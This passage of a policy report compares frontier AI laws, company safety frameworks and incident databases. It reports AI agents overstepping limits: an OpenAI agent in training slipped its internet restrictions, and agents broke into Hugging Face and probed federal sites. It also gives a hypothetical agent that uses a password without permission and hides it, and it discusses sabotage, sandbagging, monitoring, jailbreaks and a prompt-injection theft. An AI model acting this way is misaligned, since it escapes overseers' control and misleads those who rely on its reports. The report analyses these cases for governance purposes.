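| EU AI Act and Code | 10²⁵ calculations | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
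| RAISE | More than 10²⁶ | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

In both states, most of the duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, the maximum European fine would be about $300 million, or 300 times New York's fine for a first violation.

Under the RAISE Act, New York can fine a large developer for failing to publish its safety framework, breaking it, making false statements about it or failing to report an incident, but not simply because its model caused a disaster. A company could write a weak framework, follow it and still comply, although it would remain liable under other laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than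 detailed rules can.

New York opened its registration portal in November. A week later, the state's attorney general announced a team to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Illinois goes further than California and New York by requiring developers to hire outside evaluators.

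### Which models the laws miss

Most models fall below the limit of 10²⁶ calculations. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models above it and about 15 more above the European limit, according to CSIS. These counts are probably too low because companies rarely publish how much computing they use. The three models came from OpenAI and xAI, but Chip Dispatch names both OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register in New York.

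A computing threshold is better suited to the risk of losing control of a model than to the risk of misuse. The model most likely to escape human control is probably one of the most capable, but a criminal can choose any model that is good enough and has weak safeguards. A Carnegie Endowment analysis of SB 53 (2025) gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models fell below California's threshold even though they had been much easier to jailbreak and hijack in US government tests than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

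Newsom raised the same problem in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter California bill. He warned that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. The European Commission's AI Office can deal with this by adding a smaller model to its list. California must review its limit every year from 2027, but changing it could take a new law.

### Federal bills

No federal law yet requires American developers to guard against catastrophic misuse or loss of control. The most detailed proposal is the House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July with the Democrat Lori Trahan as a cosponsor. It borrows much of its definition of catastrophic risk from New York's RAISE Act but counts help with a cyber weapon as well as a biological one, which would close part of the gap in covering hackers. Developers would also have to treat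 any loss of control as a critical safety incident, even if nobody was hurt. The bill would cover the 2026 break-ins more clearly than RAISE does if regulators agreed that they were a loss of control.

The bill also requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks, taking into account the probability and size of each. Licensed outside organizations would assess whether the largest developers meet this standard. The assessment would depend heavily on judgment, and a company could claim enormous benefits for almost any model. BillTrack50 notes that the commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. However, officials could raise the bill's computing limit but not lower it, so they couldn't extend the bill to smaller models that became more dangerous.

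The bill would also override many state rules on frontier models. In June, an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan proposed overriding state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's objection that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

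Senators have discussed going further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let the government block a model's release. Companies could challenge a decision in federal court. The negotiators had not published the text by mid-September.

The White House has relied mainly on voluntary measures. Its executive order of June 2026 lets companies give the government early access to their models but doesn't require it. In the same month, the White House used export controls, a tool of security law, to block non-U.S. citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

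### Whether to regulate users or developers

Much of the argument over these laws is about who should carry the burden. According to a Carnegie Endowment overview (2025), those who want to regulate uses say developers need freedom to experiment without licenses and technical standards. Those who want to regulate models reply that this would move the burden onto everyone else, because every bank, school and hospital that adopts a model would have to show that it uses the model properly, while rules on models mostly affect a few large developers. The overview adds that rules on uses can be just as burdensome as rules on models, and often more so.

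Rules on users make the most sense for misuse by a person who can be found and punished. The computer scientist Andrew Ng compares an AI model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argues that it is easier to regulate the blender than the motor. Like the Delphi panelist's comparison of AI to a knife, Ng's analogy fits general skills better than help with a biological weapon, because the police may not find the person who asked for that help in time. Rules on users also don't help with loss of control, where the user may have done nothing wrong.

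People who fear misuse most don't always want to regulate users. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, experts held developers highly responsible for preventing even malicious use. Narayanan and Kapoor, who worry more about misuse than misalignment, put most of their hope in defenses such as email filters rather than in rules for developers or users.

Money also affects the argument. Developers save on testing and legal costs if the law targets criminals, while companies that only use AI would rather the developers paid. But large developers don't oppose every rule. CSIS's comparison includes one that Anthropic proposed, a transparency framework for legislators that covers only the largest developers. Such rules can benefit a company that already follows them, because its competitors then have to do the same.

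Developers of open-weight models have particular reasons to resist responsibility for misuse. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't monitor them, cut them off or recall every copy. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models completely. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in *Fortune* in 2024 that developers can't predict every use of a model, and that the threat of a shutdown would discourage programmers from building on open ones. Meta, which had released several open-weight models, refused to sign the European Code in 2025, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

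The opposing argument is that if a developer can't stop misuse after releasing an open-weight model, the decision to release it is the last chance to prevent that misuse. This is a good reason to require testing before the release of a very capable model, but a weak reason to hold its developer liable for every later crime. The AI Act takes a middle position, exempting open models from some paperwork but not from the duties that apply to the most powerful models.

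American states have mostly placed responsibility on developers, but the duties are light. The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks, according to a separate Carnegie Endowment (2025) article. The final version has no such ban. Private citizens can't sue under it, and a developer can still argue that somebody else was responsible for a harm.

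### Whether fear shaped the laws

Disinformation and jobs rank high among public concerns, but neither appears in the definitions of catastrophic risk in California's law, New York's law or the FRONTIER Act. Polls alone therefore don't explain what the frontier laws cover. Legislators may deal with these fears through other laws, but that wouldn't explain why they chose the risks that the frontier laws do cover.

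The legislative findings at the start of RAISE suggest that its requirements also draw on what companies already do. The findings mention public trust and catastrophic risk, but don't specify whether the catastrophe would come from a criminal or from the model. They also state that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, and that the law should make such disclosures mandatory and consistent. Brookings similarly finds that much of SB 53 turns into law what major companies already claim to do.

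The same small group of people also worked on several of these rules. CSIS notes that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then led the European Code's work on reducing technical risks. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, helped write both the Code and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, 2025). Newsom commissioned that report after his veto, and Li co-led it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) describes SB 53 as an attempt to carry out the report's recommendations, and as much narrower than SB 1047. CSIS thinks this shared work explains why the rules are so similar, though it didn't measure how much influence anyone had.

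The laws cover loss of control, which is the best evidence that the public's ranking of risks didn't decide what went into them. According to CSIS, California's SB 53 was the first of the state bills to include this risk, and New York, Illinois and a Massachusetts bill followed. California acted in 2025, before the break-ins by AI agents, when there was little public pressure to do so. Specialists had been warning about the risk for years, and many of them helped with the drafting.

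Fear of misuse is easier to see in Washington. Senator Ted Cruz, one of the negotiators of the Senate draft, said it addresses catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. The White House began to consider reviewing models before release after Anthropic's Mythos reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. That ability could lead to misuse or system failure, so the government's reaction doesn't show which worried officials more.

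System failures have also changed the debate. In August, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act and have a committee take up the bill in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). The kill switch had disappeared from the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York by June, but in September New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, said the state could require one (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). These proposals suggest that politicians respond more to recent events than to a stable ranking of fears.

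### Britain's proposal for human control

On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. In a warning letter to him dated November 29, the AI Security Institute's leaders wrote that nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently does what its developers intend (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*).

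The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists what Burnham wants countries to agree on. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to notice when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check their work. Last, AI should benefit the public and stay out of the hands of "bad actors". The list puts control before misuse, while most Americans in the Quinnipiac poll ranked the two dangers the other way round.

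Burnham's plans for British law still focus on attacks. In the same announcement, he promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours and impose tougher fines on those that cut corners. He also ordered a review of every government department's cyber defenses after the attack on the work and pensions ministry.

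The international agreement, which Burnham calls the Manchester Compact, is at a much earlier stage. Britain hopes to conclude it during its G20 presidency in 2027, and the AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the group's next meeting in Miami. Countries would then have to decide whether the standards are binding, who would check compliance and what would happen to a developer that lost control of a model.

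## How AI companies divide their safety effort

California and New York require the largest developers to publish a safety framework but let them decide most of the details, so the frameworks depend largely on which dangers the companies take seriously. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind generally define misuse more precisely than misalignment in their frameworks and attach firmer safeguards to it. Their work is less one-sided than their frameworks. For example, OpenAI twice halted training of its most advanced models in 2026, at least partly because of what its models had done.

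### How a safety framework works

A company first decides which abilities would make a model dangerous and sets a threshold for each. It then tests new models, and if one reaches or might reach a threshold, the company adds safeguards before going further. Suppose the threshold is helping someone with a science degree make a known chemical weapon. Testers could compare volunteers who use the model with volunteers who have only the internet. If the model helps a lot, the company might install filters that block requests for that kind of help. It would also protect the model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned, because a thief could run a stolen copy without the filters.

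*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists other features that many companies' safety frameworks share. Companies commit to halting development if a dangerous ability appears before the safeguards are ready. They also intend to test models without underestimating their abilities. For example, a model that refuses to discuss weapons may appear to know little about them, so testers need a version that answers.

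Exams are better for assessing the risk of misuse than the risk of misalignment, because they can show what a model knows about viruses but don't reliably predict what it will do when it has a choice.

### What the thresholds cover

The three companies' frameworks compare as follows:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | July 2026 | April 2025 | April 2026 |
| Misuse | Chemical and biological weapons (two thresholds) | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks | Weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation |
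| Misalignment | AI systems in high-stakes settings | No separate category | Combined with AI research |
| AI that speeds up AI research | One threshold | One category | Combined with misalignment |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets two thresholds for help with weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if a well-funded team developing new weapons that could be as deadly as COVID-19 or worse could use it in place of a leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred.

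The threshold for misalignment is vaguer. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have "extensive" access to sensitive assets and a "moderate" capacity for independent action and subterfuge, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage leading to a later catastrophe. For example, a model that helps train its successor could tamper with the training. Testers can count how many steps a novice gets right with a model's help, but reasonable people could disagree about whether a model's access is extensive.

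Anthropic also makes stronger promises about weapons than about misalignment. For weapons, it promises to keep its filters, access controls and security at least as strong as they are now. For misalignment, it promises to publish regular Risk Reports describing its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk. It recommends stronger measures for the whole industry, such as limiting models' opportunities for sabotage, but says it can't commit to following those recommendations alone.

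The most quantitative threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic considers it met if models could replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI seems to have doubled the pace of progress, so that two years' progress happens in one. For example, if models normally improve in a year as much as they would from 9 times more computing power, a doubled pace would mean improving as much as they would from 81 times more.

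Applying even these numbers takes judgment. On November 9, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though this was uncertain. In a filing the next day, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the research is going.

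Crossing this threshold commits Anthropic to more concrete work on misalignment than crossing the misalignment threshold does. The company plans to log all critical AI development, search the logs for bad behavior by people and models, assess its models' alignment systematically and have an outside expert review the results. A reader who looked only at the row labeled "misaligned" would underestimate how much of the policy deals with misalignment. The table of thresholds also has no row for cyberattacks, but Anthropic deals with dangers outside the framework in other ways, such as through its Usage Policy.

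OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks AI's abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and self-improvement. Each has a "High" level, at which a model makes existing routes to severe harm easier, and a "Critical" level, at which it opens new ones. When OpenAI introduced this version, it put abilities that did not yet meet its criteria for tracking into a separate group called "Research Categories". These included long-range autonomy, deliberately underperforming in tests, and undermining safeguards, all of which a misaligned model could use against its developer.

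*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post, notes that cybersecurity was the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment, and that OpenAI had not yet specified its response to abilities rated Critical. The link between hacking and misalignment makes sense, because a model that can break into a bank's network may also be able to escape its developer's network.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without added safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened these definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest measures, and that it also applies safeguards before a model reaches these levels. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, the April 2026 update merged the misalignment and AI research categories.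 The merger is reasonable because a model that does AI research has unusually good opportunities to sabotage that research, but it makes the two dangers harder to compare. The analysis describes the update as an improvement overall but finds that the company still relies on internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

### Anthropic's safeguards against weapons

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, which it called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), as a precaution. It had not established that the model could help a novice make a chemical or biological weapon, but its tests could no longer clearly rule this out, as they had for earlier models.

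The safeguards had two parts. Classifiers, AI programs that check a conversation for dangerous content, blocked help with a narrow range of weapons while letting most scientific questions through. Tighter security made the model's weights harder to steal. Anthropic now also gives some trusted users exemptions from the classifiers, pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, and gathers intelligence on attackers.

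When Anthropic activated these safeguards, its policy tied each level of model ability to a set of protections. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, explains that the company had committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic dropped that approach in February 2026. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe.

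This is a real problem, but if every company reasons the same way, none will stop first. Anthropic has partly addressed this by making commitments that apply only when it can be confident that its main competitors are doing the same.

Anthropic kept its weapons safeguards after the change. ASL-3 remains the minimum, and the company has promised protection at least that strong against the most likely routes to new kinds of weapons. It also plans to tell policymakers which routes worry it most and how to detect them early.

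Anthropic can also measure its progress in finding jailbreaks. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal of building an internal system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bounty program combined. In October 2026 the company reported that it had met this goal, after comparing the system with bounties on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. Anthropic can offer a prize for a successful jailbreak because it is easy to recognize. Offering one for evidence that a model is secretly misaligned would be much harder, because nobody agrees on what would prove it.

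### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

An incident, rather than a test result, prompted OpenAI's pause. The company was already on alert after the break-in at Hugging Face in July. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, describes how OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which had not covered every training run in which models could use tools.

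On September 20, an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in the restrictions that should have kept it off the live internet during a search task, and it sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI's monitoring system detected the behavior within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and staff stopped the run after two and a half hours. In August, OpenAI had said that after its highest-priority alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. If that rule applied here, staff stopped the run about two hours late.

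OpenAI says the pause ran from September 20 to October 1, but the wider halt seems to have started some days into that period. *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (IANS, 2026) quotes the company as saying it first stopped the affected run and "subsequently decided" to pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the wider pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed on September 25 that its agents had also behaved unexpectedly on federal websites during the summer.

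The company said its safety case, a structured argument that the training was safe, had assumed that the model couldn't reach the internet and that monitoring would catch it if it did. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring caught it, so the incident is evidence that the model's containment was weak and that monitoring was worth having.

OpenAI blocked the gap at two independent points. The Chinese newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that OpenAI also decided to abandon the affected run and start a new one with more alignment training, even though its reward system already penalized such escapes. OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning on frontier models. It called full safety cases, like those in aviation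 and nuclear power, an aspiration.

By November OpenAI had reorganized its safeguards around three stages, which it described in *Managing frontier AI risk*. During research it relies on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Research models train offline, and OpenAI can stop their output within 35 seconds of an order. Employees then try a model in their own work, where it can reach the internet, internal messages and source code. At this stage the company relies more on alignment, classifiers and monitoring. After public release, OpenAI also investigates users who may be seeking help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

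How AI companies divide their safety effort depends partly on whether a model has been released. Before release, most of the immediate danger comes from the model itself, because the public can't yet misuse it, although an employee or a thief could. After release, the company has to deal with public misuse as well.

The framework's cybersecurity category did contribute to the summer's changes. On August 7, OpenAI decided that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level and began to monitor all use of the model with tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on September 1, making Astra the company's first model at that level. Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A category that sounds as if it covers misuse had therefore triggered protection against misalignment. OpenAI still concluded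 in August that it needed a broader approach than its existing framework.

### Measuring the effort

Published research is one rough measure of how AI companies divide their safety effort. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 papers on developing AI safely that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It sorts them into nine approaches and reports few or no papers on several subjects, including models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to study them.

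The count is now out of date, and nobody seems to have published an equivalent one since. It also doesn't show how companies divided their work between misuse and misalignment, because it sorts research by method. Making a model more robust, for instance, can help against both criminals and accidents. Companies may also keep misuse research secret to avoid helping attackers, which would make misalignment look like a larger share of the work than it is.

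Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) devotes a section of more than 65 pages to misalignment in high-stakes settings. Anthropic argues there that its models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely. The section also describes Anthropic's monitoring and includes Claude's review of the assessment. Its length may reflect how hard the question is more than how much effort went into it, since Anthropic could report the result in a few pages if a good test for misalignment existed.

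Computing power is a better measure because it costs money every day. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it monitors, though the figure varies widely between tasks. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reported that an early version of the company's weapons filters added 23.7 percent. By this measure, the two kinds of protection cost about the same for each use of a model. The total cost also depends on how many uses each covers, and filters usually become cheaper as engineers improve them.

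Reports about staff are harder to interpret. The *Financial Times* reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability after its models entered real systems during tests, according to the 北京商报 report. That would be a large shift toward preventing system failure, but "reliability" could include ordinary outages, and the report doesn't include the number of staff already working on misuse.

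### What outsiders can't see

None of the three companies publishes a budget that separates spending on misuse from spending on misalignment. An accurate one would be difficult to produce, because the same engineer may build a monitor that detects both criminals' instructions and harmful actions an agent takes on its own. Anthropic's Risk Reports also leave out some sensitive details, such as parts of its training methods.

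OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot in which four outside organizations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) work inside the company to evaluate the alignment of OpenAI's models and the company's safeguards and monitoring. The pilot has rules on conflicts of interest, settling disputes and when the assessors may publish. The assessors may learn how well the safeguards work without learning whether OpenAI spends its money on the right danger.

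### Why companies might favor misuse

The frameworks may be more precise about misuse because misuse is easier to test. Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that misuse depends on what safeguards developers install and how they test them. Loss of control depends on how carefully they train a model, how well they can see what it is doing inside, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. A company can test a filter by attacking it, but it can't yet determine a model's aims by looking inside it.

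In July 2026 OpenAI reported that using a model built for long tasks internally had revealed new kinds of failure that its existing tests had missed. It could then replay those situations with new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the misaligned actions. OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. Incidents can therefore make misalignment easier to test, though only for failures that somebody has already noticed. Misuse tests have limits too, since Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards without knowing whether its model was dangerous enough to need them.

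Pressure from customers and governments could also lead companies to focus on misuse, because officials have often asked for tests of weapons and hacking. But governments now ask about misalignment as well. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets Californian and European rules, covers loss of control as well as misuse. After the summer's incidents, according to Condon, lawmakers pressed companies to slow down and stop agents from acting on their own. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November on the same day that Burnham called for human control, proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. If outside pressure shapes companies' priorities, misalignment should receive more of their attention than it did in 2025.

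Companies can limit their liability by blaming users, as OpenAI tried to do in the Raine case. This may explain what their lawyers argue in court, but it doesn't explain well why their safety frameworks emphasize misuse. A company that installs filters against misuse accepts some responsibility for preventing it, and a victim's lawyer could then ask why the filters failed.

The division may also depend partly on which work companies count as safety. Training a model to follow instructions and admit mistakes makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company may pay for that work as product development. Weapons filters do little for most customers and sometimes block legitimate questions. Unless the company has formally promised to keep them, a manager who wants to cut costs or complaints has a reason to weaken them. A company whose framework concentrates on misuse may therefore expect commercial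 pressure to lead it to do some of the alignment work anyway.

Commercial pressure works best for problems that customers notice. A customer will complain about an agent that ignores instructions, but may be satisfied with one that finishes a task by using a password it had no permission to use. If the agent also hides what it did, the company could lose sales by fixing the problem, because the safer version would finish fewer tasks.

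## What the record of incidents shows

The simplest test of whether people are right to fear misuse more than system failure is whether misuse has done more harm so far. In the most detailed public record, about half of the reported incidents were intentional, and malicious actors account for more incidents than any other category. This is only modest support for the fear of misuse, because the record consists mainly of news stories and counts a small fraud the same as a death.

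### How the databases work

The AI Incident Database collects cases in which AI systems caused harm or failed in use. Contributors submit news reports, and editors review them and combine reports of the same event into one incident. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) counted 869 incidents in the database as of January 2025, based on 4,406 reports.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes its incidents from the same database, so it is not a separate record. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* explains that the tracker uses language models to classify 1,600 of these incidents. The models label each one by cause, intent, type of harm and severity, using the AI Risk Repository's scheme.

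The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, searches more widely. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the OECD's supplier processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the events about AI into incidents (where AI led to harm), hazards (where it plausibly could) and unrelated news. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards in mid-September 2026 and about 19,660 by early December, an increase of about 25 a day.

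Some of these entries describe no harm. In September they included a warning by China's security minister about foreign spies using AI, and one by Anthropic's chief executive that AI agents could take over the internet. The total therefore rises when people talk about danger as well as when AI hurts someone. The labels cover such things as the type of harm and the industry, but not whether anyone intended the harm, so the monitor is little help in comparing misuse with failure.

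### How much of the harm is deliberate

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's incident tracker is the best source for comparing misuse with failure. Malicious actors are the largest of its seven categories, followed by system failures and limitations. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation make up the vast majority of the malicious cases, and the AI systems involved are most often used to make deepfake videos.

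Reported incidents have been shifting toward misuse. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the intentional share of incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share caused by systems that weren't capable or reliable enough fell. Booth (2026) reports in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that incidents involving malicious actors had increased eightfold since 2022. Reported incidents of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025.

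The intentional half isn't all misuse, since the scheme also counts harm that someone expected but didn't want. The other half isn't all system failure either, because it includes careless use. A recent batch of cases makes the mixture easier to see. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorted the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026 into ten themes:

| Theme | New incidents |
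|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 27 |
| Political and civic influence | 25 |
| Errors in legal and other formal records | 19 |
| Vehicles, robots and other physical systems | 18 |
| Sexual images | 12 |
| Other misuse of people's identity or privacy | 12 |
| Chatbots and self-harm, violence or bad advice | 11 |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 11 |
| Decisions by public bodies and other institutions | 8 |
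| Jobs, pricing and profiling | 5 |

Scams, political influence, sexual images and the misuse of people's identity are mostly deliberate, and together they make up 76 incidents, or 51 percent. Errors in formal records and physical systems are mostly unintended and make up 25 percent. The rest could be either. This split is rough and has exceptions. The political theme includes an accident in which the chatbot Grok reportedly told people that a genuine video of Israel's prime minister was a deepfake. Many of the errors in formal records occurred because lawyers carelessly filed citations that a chatbot had made up.

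### What developers and researchers expect

If the record is roughly right, the people who build AI models pay too little attention to misuse. Rao and colleagues compared the incidents with two lists of possible risks. Developers' risks came from model cards, the documents that describe a model's uses and limits, on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. Researchers' risks came from an earlier version of the AI Risk Repository, with 967 entries. These are the shares for five of the seven categories:

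| Category | Developers' risks (%) | Researchers' risks (%) | Recorded harms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4 | 17 | Over 22 |
| Misinformation | 10 | 6 | 13 |
| Privacy and security | 3 | 12 | 8 |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2 | 18 | 4 |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | Under 1 | 7 | 2 |

The other two categories, bias or toxic content and system failures, together made up about 81 percent of the risks that developers mentioned but only 51 percent of recorded harms. By this measure, developers greatly underrate misuse, and researchers underrate it slightly. Rao and colleagues suggest that misuse is hard to foresee because it depends on what unpredictable people do with a model.

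However, model cards are weak evidence of what developers fear. Of the 64,116 cards with a section on risks, about 85 percent had no real information in that section, usually because the developer had left the standard template unfilled. Each card also describes only one model, so the developer of a speech transcription program may be right to list the accents it transcribes poorly and leave out fraud, even if fraud is common across AI as a whole. The largest companies describe misuse at length in their safety frameworks, which the study didn't cover.

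Researchers' lists cover future harms, so a gap between them and the record of past harm isn't necessarily a mistake. Social and economic damage takes longer to appear than a scam and is harder to trace to AI. The same could be true of misalignment. At the start of 2025, cases of AI pursuing its own goals made up less than 1 percent of recorded harms, so the record at that time strongly supported fearing misuse more than misalignment.

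The record was less clear about other failures. In early 2025, system failures made up 24 percent of recorded harms, slightly more than malicious use, and bias and toxic content made up 27 percent. Malicious actors now rank first in the MIT tracker, which uses the same categories. Part of that change could be due to the two projects using different language models and instructions to sort incidents.

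### Why the counts mislead

The number of incidents depends heavily on what journalists report and what editors look for. Fifteen of the 148 new incidents come from Kosovo, where Atherton, an editor, had noticed reports of fake videos around an election and searched the local news for earlier cases. All 15 fall under scams or political influence. Without them, the share of new incidents in mostly deliberate categories would be 46 percent instead of 51.

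Because the record relies on the news, it is also harder to use as a test of people's fears. If the same stories about deepfake scams fill both people's memories and the database, the two will match whether or not scams are the greater danger.

Errors that attract little attention are especially likely to be missing from the database. In the 47-country survey, more people had encountered inaccurate AI output than manipulation, yet newspapers report few wrong answers. The database's editors add some serious failures only years later. In mid-2026 they added a case from February 2023, when Google's earthquake alert system reportedly underestimated a huge earthquake in Turkey and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people. They also added a wrongful arrest from 2021 that allegedly followed a false lead from facial recognition.

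Misuse goes unrecorded too, because some victims of fraud are ashamed and others never learn that AI was involved. Atherton told Booth that all the world's reporting covers only "a fraction of the lived realities" of people harmed by AI. Nobody knows whether the unrecorded cases include more misuse or more failure. Errors are probably more numerous, since people use chatbots constantly and most users aren't criminals, but a typical unrecorded error may be much less harmful than a typical unrecorded fraud.

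Counting every incident once also hides differences in scale. A scam that used a fake picture of a missing puppy to get money, supposedly for a vet, counts as one incident, and so does an AI platform reportedly used by scam networks linked to $75 million in proceeds. By one estimate that Booth cites, Grok was producing about 6,700 sexualized images an hour in early 2026. If each image counted as an incident, the images from a single hour would outnumber all the incidents in the MIT tracker by about four to one, and almost all recorded harm would be misuse.

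Weighting incidents by severity would help if people could agree on how severe each one was. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two reviewers separately rated ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The language models did better on causes, where every model tested matched the reviewers' final labels more often than the reviewers had first matched each other. The sample is tiny, but the tracker's split by intent seems more trustworthy than its severity ratings.

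### Comparing money and deaths

Money lost is a more natural measure of fraud than the number of incidents. Among the new incidents, reported losses to individual victims range from about $2,000 to nearly $1 million. A man in India sent the smaller amount after hearing a cloned voice of a relative, and a Canadian pensioner lost the larger amount after seeing a deepfake of Prime Minister Mark Carney. A British father reportedly lost £140,000 to a similar scheme.

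The system failures in the same batch rarely involve a reported financial loss. Discord's moderation software reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake, and several law firms had to explain invented quotations to judges, but nobody lost a specific sum that reporters could cite. One exception is a trading bot linked to Grok that sent $200,000 in tokens to a stranger who had given it instructions in Morse code. That was a prompt injection, so it was as much an attack as a failure.

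Comparing reported losses would make misuse look more harmful than failure even if failures cost just as much. A fraud victim can read the loss from a bank statement, but pricing a wrongful arrest requires putting a value on days in jail, and pricing a chatbot's bad advice requires working out what the user would have done without it. Companies that lose money because of their own software also have little reason to publicize it. Reported fraud losses are good evidence that misuse does serious harm, but showing that it does more harm than failure would require an equally careful estimate of the cost of failures.

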